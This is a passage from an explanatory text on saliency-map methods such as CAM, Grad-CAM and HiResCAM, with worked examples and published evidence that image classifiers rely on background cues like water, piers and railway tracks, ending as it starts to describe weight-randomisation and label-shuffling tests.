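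Later layers respond to larger and more meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects. But many networks end in fully connected layers, which mix the cells together and lose their positions, so Grad-CAM usually makes its map from the last convolutional layer.

### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks with a particularly simple ending. Global average pooling replaces each channel with its average over all Z cells, and one fully connected layer turns these averages into class scores. Leaving aside a constant, the score for class c is

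S_c = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) · Σ Aₖ(cell),

where Aₖ is channel k, wₖ is its weight for class c, and the second sum runs over the cells. Swapping the order of the sums gives every cell a value of its own:

M_c(cell) = Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(cell).

This grid is the class activation map, or CAM, and its average over the cells is the class score.

Suppose the hull channel is 1 in the boat cell and 0 in the pier cell, and the plank channel is the reverse. If the weights for "boat" are 2 on the hull channel and 0.5 on the plank channel, its map is 2 at the boat and 0.5 at the pier. If the weights for "dock" are −0.5 and 3, its map is −0.5 at the boat and 3 at the pier. Both classes use the same feature maps but different weights, which makes each result specific to its class. In one photograph from Zhou and colleagues, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part of a building, and the map for "palace" highlighted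 the flat lower part.

Most networks of the time did not end this way, so Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers and retrain the networks. In most cases, this lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points.

### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the weights of that special last layer with gradients, which any convolutional network can supply without retraining. The method first computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every channel. It then averages each channel's gradients into a single weight:

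αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂S_c/∂Aₖ(cell).

Next it adds up the channels using these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

map(cell) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(cell)).

Finally, software enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1.

In a network with global average pooling, the gradient is wₖ/Z in every cell of channel k, so averaging doesn't change it, and Grad-CAM reproduces the class activation map up to a constant factor.

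On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM's heatmap for "cat" covered only the cat, whereas Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same map for both animals. Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the two methods' maps together to get a detailed map that is specific to a class. The fine detail in the combined map comes entirely from Guided Backpropagation, which fails randomisation tests that Grad-CAM passes.

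### The cost of averaging

In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) object to the averaging step because a network may use the same channel differently in different places, and a single weight per channel erases that difference. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by the gradient in its own cell before adding up the channels.

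One channel and two locations are enough to see the effect. Let the score be 3 times the activation at the boat minus the activation at the pier:

| | Boat | Pier |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 3 | −1 |
| Grad-CAM: average gradient (1) times activation | 1 | 1 |
| HiResCAM: own gradient times activation | 3 | −1 |

Grad-CAM marks both places equally, although the pier lowers the "boat" score. If the activation at the pier were 2, Grad-CAM would make the pier twice as bright as the boat, even though the score would fall from 2 to 1. With equal activations and gradients of 2 at the boat and 0 at the pier, Grad-CAM would again mark both places equally, even though the pier would have no effect on the score. Grad-CAM can also miss a region that raises the score. With gradients of 1 at the boat and −3 at the pier, the average is −1, so ReLU blanks the whole map, including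 the boat.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested this on a trained network that could not use part of its input. The network was similar to VGG16, an older classifier with several fully connected layers, but they permanently set to zero the weights leading out of the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of its last feature maps. As a result, the bottom 54 rows of pixels in the photograph, 24 per cent of its area, could not affect any score. The network still classified 66.5 per cent of test photographs correctly, against 71.5 per cent for an unmasked version.

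They then made 100 composite pictures, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the hidden strip. They scored each map by taking the square root of the sum of its squared values inside the strip, as a percentage of the same quantity for the whole map. An evenly bright map would score about 49%.

| Method | What sets the weight of a channel | Hidden strip |
|---|---|---|
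| Grad-CAM | average gradient | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | average of positive gradients, adjusted by higher derivatives | 28.8 |
| XGrad-CAM | average gradient, weighted by activation | 23.8 |
| Score-CAM | score when the picture is masked by the channel | 19.9 |
| Ablation-CAM | fall in the score when the channel is set to zero | 21.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | main pattern in the activations, whatever the class | 51.7 |
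| HiResCAM | no single weight; each cell keeps its own gradient | 0.0 |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM do not use gradients, yet they fail in the same way, so the problem is giving each channel a single weight, not the gradient. The hidden animal activates the same channels as the visible one, and those channels have positive weights because of the visible rows. The pictures were designed to provoke this error, and ordinary photographs may show less of it. Still, the experiment rules out the usual defence of a surprising heatmap, that the network might be using the region in an unexpected way.

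A test in Birchfield (2026), *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook written with AI assistance, is harder to interpret. Birchfield trained a small classifier to tell cats from cars, with a white square in the top-left corner of every car picture. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell in that corner for all test pictures with the square and for 92 per cent of those without it. With plain gradients, the brightest point fell there for 56 per cent of the pictures without the square. Birchfield counts this in Grad-CAM's favour because it exposes the shortcut even when the square is missing. The classifier may indeed use the empty corner, since a missing square suggests a cat. But someone who saw only pictures without the square would see ordinary background highlighted and have no way to guess why.

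### When HiResCAM is guaranteed to be faithful

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is faithful if the network ends in exactly one fully connected layer and the map comes from the last convolutional layer. The score is then a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, with a separate weight for each cell of each channel. The gradient at a cell is its weight, so gradient times activation is exactly what the cell adds to the score. HiResCAM is in effect gradient times input, with the feature maps as the input. Because a weighted sum has no flat part, HiResCAM avoids the saturation that makes that method fail at the pixels.

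Standard ResNets, GoogLeNets and DenseNets meet both conditions, but they also use global average pooling. This makes the gradient uniform within each channel, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at the last layer. VGG networks have several fully connected layers, so the guarantee does not cover them. HiResCAM can therefore differ from Grad-CAM and still be provably faithful only in networks that pass their feature maps to a single fully connected layer without pooling. Draelos and Carin had to build such variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 for their comparison.

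In these variants, Grad-CAM's maps for boats lay at an average distance of 0.96 and 0.99 from the locations the model used, compared with about 3 for aeroplanes and 0.7 for potted plants. HiResCAM's distance is 0 for every class, but only because the proof uses its map as the reference. A side-by-side comparison of the two maps by crowd workers is more informative. For boats, they judged Grad-CAM's map more focused on the boat 49 per cent of the time and HiResCAM's 34 per cent, even though Grad-CAM's map was less faithful to the model.

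### A cell is not a patch of pixels

The guarantee covers the step from cells to score, and it leaves out the step from pixels to cells. The receptive field of a cell is the region of the photograph that can influence it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width as

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · (product of the strides of all earlier layers),

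where kₗ is the filter width in layer l and a stride is the number of positions a filter moves at a time. Three layers with filters of width 3 and stride 1 give 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels. If the first layer has a stride of 2, the width grows to 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11.

Receptive fields become very large in deep networks. The accompanying code library, *receptive field*, lists a field 483 pixels wide for the last layer of ResNet-50, whose cells are only 32 pixels apart. On a 224-pixel photograph, every cell can therefore depend on every pixel. However, *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) showed that a pixel's influence falls off roughly like a bell curve from the centre of the field, and that the effective field takes up only a fraction of the theoretical one.

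In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) tested which pixels affect individual cells. They altered a photograph in up to 500 small steps to push one cell's activation towards zero, and recorded how much each pixel changed. In a ResNet-101 given a photograph of a bear, some cells depended on the head or an ear, while others depended on the whole body and the background. In the deeper of their face-recognition networks, cells in the top row depended mostly on the middle of the face. These results contradict the assumption behind enlarging the grid, that a cell describes the pixels beneath it. However, they are only a few displayed examples, and they show which pixels can change a cell's activation, which is not quite the same as where that activation came from.

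The two-location example shows what can go wrong. Let h and p be the evidence in the hull pixels and the pier pixels, both equal to 1. Suppose that the boat cell has a wide receptive field and an activation of 0.2h + 0.8p, and that the pier cell's activation is p. Both activations are still 1, and HiResCAM still gives 3 and −1. In terms of pixels, however, the score is

3(0.2h + 0.8p) − p = 0.6h + 1.4p.

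Removing the pier would lower the score from 2 to 0.6, but removing the hull would lower it to 1.4. The map is correct about the cells, but a viewer who read it as a map of the photograph would conclude that the pier counted against "boat", when the pier was the main evidence for that label.

The masked network of Taimeskhanov and colleagues has the same gap on a larger scale. HiResCAM left 61 per cent of the picture blank, although only 24 per cent was hidden from the network. Pixels in the band that was blank but not hidden could still affect the score through cells higher up.

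### Layer, enlargement and ReLU

An earlier layer gives a finer grid with smaller receptive fields, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps became much less specific to a class there. HiResCAM also loses its guarantee at earlier layers. A late layer can be too coarse for a small object. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) argue that an object must cover about four cells before the brightest point can reliably land inside it. In their brain scans, pituitary tumours covered on average 0.9 of a cell in an 8 by 8 grid, and Grad-CAM's brightest point hit the tumour in 1.3 per cent of cases. A boat that fills 5 per cent of a photograph covers about two and a half cells of a 7 by 7 grid, so the brightest point could land on the pier simply because of where the grid lines fall.

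Enlarging the heatmap turns its 49 cell values into 50,176 pixel values. Bilinear interpolation, the usual method, gives each pixel a blend of the nearest cell values. If the boat cell has a value of 3 and the neighbouring pier cell has a value of 0, a pixel halfway between their centres gets 1.5, whatever the image shows there. The interpolation therefore creates the blob's smooth edge. Rescaling also hides how large the values were, because cell values of 3 and 1 produce the same picture as 0.003 and 0.001.

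ReLU sets negative values to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues used it because they wanted to show only positive influence on the class. They reasoned that negative regions probably belong to other classes, and their maps located objects less well without ReLU. But ReLU also hides some of the evidence the classifier used. HiResCAM's values of 3 and −1 become 3 and 0, so a pier that counted against "boat" looks the same as one the network ignored. Drawing negative values in a second colour would preserve the difference.

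### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Much recent work tries to find better channel weights. ADAPT-CAM, from *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026), adapts the weights to each picture and lightly blurs the grid before enlarging it. PCG-CAM (2025), as Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues describe it, derives each channel's weight from the main pattern in the gradients, then takes the absolute value of the map. Both methods keep one weight per channel, so they would still mark the boat and pier equally in the two-location example. IP-CAM (2025) adds layers that need further training, so it explains a modified network.

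SVD-Fusion CAM arranges the gradients in a table with one row per cell and one column per channel, instead of reducing each channel's gradients to a single weight. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a table into simple patterns, and keeps only the strongest few. Keeping every pattern gives HiResCAM, while replacing each column with its average gives Grad-CAM. The boat example has one channel and therefore only one pattern, so the result is again 3 and −1 before ReLU.

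The method then merges maps from a coarse and a finer layer, which accounts for most of its improvement. On the brain scans, the brightest point fell inside the tumour in 25.4 per cent of cases for HiResCAM, 25.8 per cent for the new weighting alone and 43.3 per cent after merging. The strongest pattern holds only 30 to 35 per cent of the gradient's energy (its summed squares), and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues acknowledge that they give up some fidelity to the gradient for a more concentrated map. Locating tumours more accurately therefore does not show that the map is more faithful. Winsor-CAM (2026) also merges layers, but it uses all of them and limits extreme values at a percentile the user picks.

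*Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) maps a network's uncertainty instead of its support for a class. The network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ for each of K classes, and its lack of evidence is K / Σ(eₖ + 1). With two classes, evidence of 8 for "boat" and 0 for "dock" gives 2/10 = 0.2. Evidence of 4 for each also gives 0.2, but here the classes conflict, and a second map shows where. These maps build on FullGrad, a 2019 method that splits the score exactly into contributions from the pixels and from the network's constant terms. They could show that the pier supports a rival label, which an ordinary heatmap for "boat" leaves out, but they require a network that outputs such evidence values.

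FAME does not use a grid, so its result does not depend on where a cell sits. To explain a label, Zhang and Günther change the pixels step by step to lower the class score, then display the size of each change after blurring. But like a plain gradient map, the result shows which pixels could change the score, not how much each one contributed to it.

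## Why would a boat classifier rely on water or a pier?

Training labels do not mark where the boat is, so ordinary training does not favor the hull over the pier. The classifier learns to use any feature that helps predict the label, whether or not it is part of the boat.

### Photographs with and without piers

Suppose that a training set holds 1,000 photographs with a boat and 1,000 without. A classifier can use two features. The first is a hull detector, which responds to 90 per cent of the boats and, by mistake, to 10 per cent of the other photographs. The second is a pier detector that makes no mistakes about piers. Piers appear in 800 of the boat photographs and in 50 of the others. If the hull detector's errors have nothing to do with piers, these invented numbers give the following counts:

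| In the photograph | Boat | No boat | Better guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull detected, pier | 720 | 5 | boat |
| Hull detected, no pier | 180 | 95 | boat |
| No hull detected, pier | 80 | 45 | boat |
| Neither | 20 | 855 | no boat |

A rule based on the hull alone is right for 1,800 of the 2,000 photographs, or 90 per cent, and one based on the pier alone is right for 87.5 per cent. The most accurate rule answers "boat" when either feature is present, so a pier alone is enough for that label. It is right for 1,835 photographs, or 91.75 per cent.

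The arithmetic of training supports the same conclusion. A simple classifier adds up the weights of the features it detects, plus a constant, and turns the total into a probability p of "boat". For each photograph, training changes the weight of every detected feature in proportion to y − p, where y is 1 for a boat and 0 otherwise. If the weights and the constant start at zero, p is 0.5 for every photograph. The hull's weight then increases in proportion to 900 × 0.5 − 100 × 0.5 = 400, and the pier's in proportion to 800 × 0.5 − 50 × 0.5 = 375, so the pier's weight initially grows almost as fast as the hull's. The pier's weight is still positive at the end of training because the pier helps identify boats that the hull detector misses. If the hull detector were perfect, the pier could not improve accuracy.

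A test set from the same source has the same proportions of piers, so it gives the three rules the same accuracies as before. The difference appears only in photographs that break the link, for example 1,000 boats away from piers and 1,000 empty piers:

| Rule for answering "boat" | Accuracy, same source | Accuracy, link broken |
|---|---|---|
| Hull detected | 90% | 90% |
| Pier present | 87.5% | 0% |
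| Either one | 91.75% | 45% |

Someone who chose a classifier by its score on the ordinary test set would pick the third rule over the first.

### Boats and water in PASCAL VOC

A real comparison from 2015 resembles this example, with water in place of the pier. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object, with a box drawn around each object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that describes the edges in many small patches, measures how these descriptions deviate from a set of typical patterns, and feeds the result to a linear classifier. The other was a convolutional network first trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

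The Fisher vector classifier and the network scored similarly on boats, with average precisions of 70.88 and 77.20 per cent. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks photographs with a boat above those without, and 100 per cent means a perfect ranking. The gap of about 6 points is much smaller than the gaps of 24 points for sheep and 35 for birds, so a reader of the scores might conclude that both classifiers had learned boats about equally well.

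Bach and colleagues made heatmaps for both classifiers with layer-wise relevance propagation. Most of the network's relevance lay on the boat, while most of the Fisher vector classifier's lay on the water below. Averages over many boat photographs showed the same contrast, with the network's relevance concentrated in the middle of the picture and the Fisher vector classifier's at the bottom. Bach and colleagues concluded that test error was only a superficial guide to the quality of these models, and predicted that the Fisher vector classifier would do much worse on boats out of the water.

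To compare classes, they defined an outside-inside relevance ratio:

μ = [(1/|P_out|) · Σ R_q] / [(1/|P_in|) · Σ R_p],

where P_out and P_in are the sets of pixels outside and inside the object's box, |P_out| and |P_in| are the numbers of pixels in them, and R is a pixel's relevance. The top sum runs over the pixels q outside and the bottom sum over the pixels p inside. A high ratio indicates heavy use of context.

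The ratio compares average relevance per pixel, so it can be low even when most of the relevance lies on the context. In a 100-pixel picture, for example, the boat's box might cover 20 pixels. If the total relevance is 20 inside the box and 40 outside, the averages are 1 and 0.5, and the ratio is 0.5, even though two thirds of the relevance lies outside the box. Boxes also contain some background. Bach and colleagues mention aeroplanes photographed at an angle during take-off, and the box around a sailing boat similarly includes a good deal of sky and water on either side of the mast.

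A classifier gives weight to context only where it helps to tell one label from the others. The Fisher vector classifier's ratio was especially high for boats and aeroplanes, which usually appear with water and sky. It was also high for chairs, dining tables, potted plants and sofas, which appear together in living rooms. It was low for bicycles, cars and motorbikes, which all appear in streets, so a street does not help to tell them apart.

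### The shipwreck on land

Four years later, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) tested the same two classifiers on a photograph of a shipwreck on land. The network's heatmap still showed positive evidence for "boat" along the outline of the wreck. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmap showed strong evidence against "boat", and the classifier labelled the photograph "aeroplane". One photograph can't give an error rate, but the wrong label is the classifier's actual output, and it agrees with what the heatmaps had suggested.

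In some of the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps, boats appeared as evidence against "boat". Lapuschkin and colleagues show sailing boats with negative relevance where they stand in front of the horizon, and attribute this to the boats hiding the water. A person blocking the water also received strongly negative relevance, although people appear in almost a third of the benchmark's boat photographs. The network's heatmaps did not have this pattern.

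The 2019 paper also changed the relevance ratio by averaging only over pixels with positive relevance. If half of the water has a relevance of +1 and the other half −1, the original formula gives the water an average of 0, while the new one gives it 1. This prevents negative relevance from canceling positive relevance, but the ratio no longer reflects how much of the background is highlighted.

Lapuschkin and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between the classifiers. The Fisher vector classifier represents several areas of the image separately, including strips and quarters, so it can easily give weight to whatever usually fills the bottom. It also learned only from VOC 2007, a small dataset with limited variety, whereas the network had already learned from ImageNet.

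The comparison therefore involves more than the design of the two classifiers. Bach and colleagues adapted the network to photographs from the 2012 edition of the benchmark and trained the other classifier on those from 2007. The heatmaps also differ. For the Fisher vector classifier, the method spreads the relevance of each local feature evenly over the patch it came from. Some relevance from the edge of a boat must spill onto the water, which could raise the measured ratio, but this blurring could not have produced the label "aeroplane".

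### Ships and coasts

The network in that comparison relied mostly on the boat, but other networks use the water. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022), Moayeri, Pope and colleagues built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, including "ship". Workers outlined the object in every photograph. The researchers then added random noise either to the object or to everything else, and compared how much each reduced a classifier's accuracy.

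Some classifiers tolerate noise better than others wherever it falls, so they used a normalised measure called relative foreground sensitivity:

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā)),

where a_bg is the accuracy with noise in the background, a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is the average of the two. The measure runs from −1 to 1. If noise in the background leaves an accuracy of 0.7 and noise on the object leaves 0.9, then ā is 0.8 and the RFS is −0.2/0.4 = −0.5. A negative value means that the background matters more. For single photographs, the probability of the correct class replaces the accuracy.

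The test covered seven noise levels with ten random trials at each, or about 350,000 trials per model. All the models correctly identified more than 90 per cent of the test photographs without noise. Most were more sensitive to noise on the object on average, but for ships several were often more sensitive to noise in the background. Standard vision transformers were an exception, with high foreground sensitivity in every class. Adversarially trained ResNets, whose training includes images altered to provoke errors, had the lowest foreground sensitivity overall. Backgrounds usually cover more area than objects, but Moayeri and colleagues found similar results when they equalised the total amount of noise.

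Adding noise to the whole background does not show which part of it matters, so Moayeri and colleagues used Grad-CAM and looked at the photographs whose heatmaps concentrated most on the background. These suggested that the models recognise ships by water and coasts, and birds by twigs and branches. Because the photographs were selected for this property, they cannot show how common the pattern is.

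Grad-CAM heatmaps overlapped the objects to a similar degree across models, even though the models differed widely in their sensitivity to the background in the noise test. Someone who compared two ship classifiers by their heatmaps alone could conclude that they rely equally on the sea when one relies on it far more.

### Salient ImageNet

RIVAL10 treats the background as a single region, while Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Salient ImageNet*, looked for individual cues. They call a feature core if it is always part of the object's definition, and spurious if it is likely to appear with the object but is not part of it.

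They started with the last layer before the class scores in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because neurons in such networks are easier to interpret. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they multiplied each neuron's average activation by its weight for the class and kept the five neurons with the largest products. They call the resulting 1,160 class-neuron pairs features. For each feature, five crowd workers looked at the five photographs that activated the neuron most, each shown with a heatmap and a version altered to increase the activation. The workers decided whether the focus was on the main object, a separate object or the background. A feature counted as spurious if a majority chose either a separate object or the background.

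The workers marked 160 features as spurious, in 93 of the classes. Singla and Feizi then extended each judgement from five photographs to the 65 photographs of the class that most activated the neuron. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers in a second study agreed that the heatmaps focused on the same thing in the photographs with the strongest and weakest activations in this larger set.

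The heatmaps then served as masks for a noise test on ordinary classifiers:

noisy photograph = x + σ · (z ⊙ m),

where x is the photograph, z is random noise, m is the heatmap with values from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel. The noise is therefore strongest where the heatmap is brightest. With σ at 0.25 the content remains easy for a person to recognise, but the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell sharply in some classes:

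| Class | Region with added noise | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Drake | two spurious features, with water among the regions | 41.5 and 46.1 |
| Drake | three core features, such as the head | 0, 1.5 and 4.6 |
| Space bar | other keys | 46.2 |
| Band aid | fingers | 41.5 |
| Plate | food | 32.3 |
| Butterfly | flowers | 21.5 |
| Potter's wheel | vase | 21.5 |

With 65 photographs per feature, a fall of 41.5 points means 27 fewer correct answers. The drake, a male duck, is the closest of these classes to a boat, since both usually sit on water. The ResNet-50 identified 95.4 per cent of the drakes correctly without noise, so no one could tell from its accuracy that it depended so heavily on their surroundings. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature did.

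Four standard networks lost about as much accuracy, averaged over classes, when noise was added to spurious regions as when it was added to core regions. Singla and Feizi find this unsurprising, since standard training provides no information to distinguish the two. However, the two averages come from partly different photographs, and the masks are soft heatmaps that may not cover a feature completely. It is therefore safer to conclude that the surroundings matter a great deal than that they matter exactly as much as the object.

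### Docks recognised by boats

A classifier can also do the reverse and use boats as evidence for "dock", which is one of the ImageNet classes. The project's website, Salient ImageNet, displays the workers' answers for that class's features. For one feature, all five workers chose "separate object", with a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5, and every explanation named the boats or the ship. One worker wrote that the focus was "not on the dock but the ship".

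Workers disagreed about a second feature for the same class. On Salient ImageNet's page for this feature, three chose "main object", with confidences of 3, 2 and 1, and two chose "separate object", both with a confidence of 3. They also described the heatmaps differently. One worker saw the focus on the dock together with the boats there, another thought that some pictures focused more on the boats and the water, and a third counted two pictures with the dock highlighted and three with boats. Under the majority rule this is a core feature, so the dataset treats it as part of a dock, even though the three workers in the majority were less confident on average than the other two.

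A docked boat touches or overlaps the dock in the picture, and a blurry heatmap easily covers both, so a viewer would have trouble telling which one the classifier used. The workers' answers also describe what people saw in heatmaps of one network's neurons, not how often a classifier would misclassify an empty dock.

No published study seems to have measured how much a boat classifier relies on piers. The docks are the closest case, and the evidence on water and coasts makes reliance on piers plausible but doesn't establish it.

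### Railway tracks and newer models

CLIP models, which classify a photograph by comparing it with written labels, also seem to rely on backgrounds, despite their broader training on images paired with text. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes against 20 different backgrounds each, producing 33,000 images. The accuracy of one CLIP model fell by an average of 23.78 percentage points, with some classes losing almost nothing and others more than 50 points. Flaws in the edited images may have caused part of the fall, since comparing them with the original photographs can't separate the effect of those flaws from that of the new backgrounds.

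CLIP's top labels, averaged over all images with a railway track behind the object, were "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car". Every image contained an object from one of the 33 classes, but one of those classes was "electric locomotive", which could account for some of the train labels. The background's effect is clearer in a single image of an African elephant, which CLIP labelled correctly at first. When Agarwal and colleagues made the elephant smaller against the railway scene, the label became "freight car" and the heatmap shifted to the background.

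Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what share of errors the background causes. They grouped similar patches of an image, blocked each group in turn from contributing to CLIP's representation, and recorded how far the match with the label fell. If the resulting map overlapped the background more than the object, they attributed the error to the background. Such errors made up 9.1 per cent of errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 15.6 per cent on images with edited backgrounds. When they also shrank the object, the share rose to 33.9 per cent for the same model. A boat in a wide view of a harbour is similarly small relative to its background. On the ImageNet photographs, confusions between similar classes, such as chimpanzees and siamangs, were more common than background errors, at 46.6 per cent of errors.

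*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) finds a similar order of magnitude using a different method. It counts an error as spurious if the wrong label often occurs together with something in the photograph, as when a model sees a ski mask and mountains and answers "ski", though no skis are visible. Such errors account for up to 15 per cent of the mistakes that leading models made on man-made objects. The method infers the cause from which labels often occur together, and does not test whether removing the mask or the mountains would change the model's answer.

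Both figures count only errors, so they don't measure how often classifiers rely on context. A classifier that identifies boats by the water will usually be right. Agarwal and colleagues show such a case, in which CLIP correctly labels a water ouzel, a bird that lives along fast streams, but the heatmap highlights the surrounding water.

Chatbots that accept images have the same weakness. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked several of them whether a photograph contained a given object. Llama 3.2 recognised 96 per cent of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83 per cent of those in unusual places such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in a street scene as in a random picture. On a standard set of everyday photographs, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0 per cent of objects with a typical cue present and 67.6 per cent without it,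 and such cues made it 26 times as likely to report an absent object. Hosseini and colleagues tried many candidate cues for each object and kept the one with the largest effect, so these figures are for strong cues. Naming the misleading cue in the question did not help much.

### When is context legitimate evidence?

People use context too. Someone who sees a white smudge beside a pier will reasonably guess that it is a boat. In the invented counts, 125 photographs have a pier and no detected hull. Of these, 80 show a boat and 45 do not, so guessing "boat" is right 64 per cent of the time. If the same classifier is used where empty piers are ten times as common, the counts become 80 with a boat and 450 without. The pier is then poor evidence of a boat, and the same guess is right only 15 per cent of the time.

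How much harm this reliance does also depends on the classifier's purpose. A rule that treats piers as a sign of boats may do little harm when sorting holiday photographs. But a harbour camera that checks whether a berth is free has the pier in every frame, so the pier carries no information about whether a boat is there. A classifier that treated the pier as sufficient evidence would always report a boat.

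In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to trigger the label when the object is absent. One such feature for hummingbirds is the bird feeder, which is clearly visible in about 15 per cent of that class's training photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and four ImageNet classifiers labelled some of them "hummingbird". Some of the pictures showed bees on the feeder, and "bee" is itself an ImageNet class, so the feeder had affected the label more than an object that was actually there. The researchers also describe a similar risk with fireboats and fountains, which both come with jets of water. A classifier that has seen more jets with fireboats may call a fountain a fireboat.

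*Spawrious* (2023) uses the same criterion and tests classifiers on pictures that reverse the usual pairing of object and background. Anyone with photographs of empty piers can check this criterion, but it misses classifiers that need both the object and its context. If a classifier needs both a hull and a pier, it gives an empty pier a score of 0, so the pier doesn't count as harmful under this criterion, even though the classifier would miss every boat on a trailer. Hosseini and colleagues cover both failures by separately measuring how often a classifier recognizes the object without its cue and how often it reports the object when only the cue is present.

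Defining context as whatever lies outside the object doesn't settle when a classifier can legitimately rely on it. In Salient ImageNet, all five features for "space bar" were classed as spurious, including the neighbouring keys. But a space bar is little more than a long blank key, and a person would also identify it by its place on the keyboard. By contrast, Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that a person still recognises a ship in a dry dock, because its shape is enough without the water. Relying on context seems most defensible when the object is ambiguous or hard to see, and least defensible when the context outweighs a clear view of the object.

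Khani and Liang found that removing spurious features can lower accuracy and affect some groups more than others, a result that Moayeri and colleagues cite. In the invented counts, ignoring piers lowers accuracy by 1.75 points on photographs from the original source and raises it by 45 points on the set of empty piers and boats away from piers.

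## Do saliency maps depend on what the model has learned?

A classifier stores what it has learned in its weights. Replacing those weights with random numbers leaves the network unable to tell a boat from a teapot. If a saliency method still produces much the same map, the map must depend on something other than training, such as the photograph itself. Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea.

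### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues made a saliency map with a trained network, replaced the weights of the top layer (the one nearest the class scores) with random numbers, and made the map again for the same picture. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights were left. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained. They used a trained Inception v3 network for ImageNet photographs and randomised it in 17 stages. They also used a small convolutional network and a small fully connected one, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

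The maps were compared using four measures. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels. One used the signed scores and the other used their absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch. The fourth summarizes the edge directions in each part of each map and correlates the summaries. Identical maps score 1 on every measure, and a gradient map compared with random noise scored almost exactly 0.

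Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed as the network's learned weights were randomized, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which is the product of Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM, barely changed. For an X-ray from a competition to estimate children's bone age, Guided Backpropagation gave almost indistinguishable maps for a trained network and a fully random one.

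In maps of a junco, a small bird, made with Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the bird was still recognisable after many stages of randomisation. The rank correlation of absolute values stayed high, but the rank correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Suppose the hull scores 0.6 and the pier −0.3 with the trained network, and −0.6 and 0.3 with the randomised one. A heatmap of absolute values would look the same for both networks, even though the hull has changed from evidence for "boat" to evidence against it.

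Sundararajan and Taly, two of the creators of Integrated Gradients, replied to an earlier version of this work in a short paper, *A Note about* (2018). They argued that the trained and random networks' maps looked alike because the maps showed absolute values. When they displayed positive and negative scores separately, the trained network's maps highlighted whole strokes of a digit and the random networks' maps looked disjointed. The total of the attributions also falls when randomisation destroys the class score, because of completeness, but rescaling every map to the same range hides this. The defence holds for the signed scores, but it doesn't help someone who sees only a rescaled heatmap of absolute values.

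The result for Guided Backpropagation also needs a correction. A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical to the Guided Backpropagation maps, even in a corner where Grad-CAM was zero and the product of the two should have been zero too. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later confirmed that a bug in the code had kept both methods' maps unchanged when the early layers were randomised. In their run, Guided Backpropagation still gave the same map after they randomised the last layer, so the method does ignore the later layers, but not the whole network.

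Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test, but the result is not clear-cut. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) points out that coarse maps stay structurally similar after randomisation simply because their resolution is low. In Adebayo and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps were among those that changed least, as measured by SSIM.

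### Shuffling the labels

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled "7", and trained a network until it got more than 95 per cent of these labels right. The network could do this only by memorising the pictures, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

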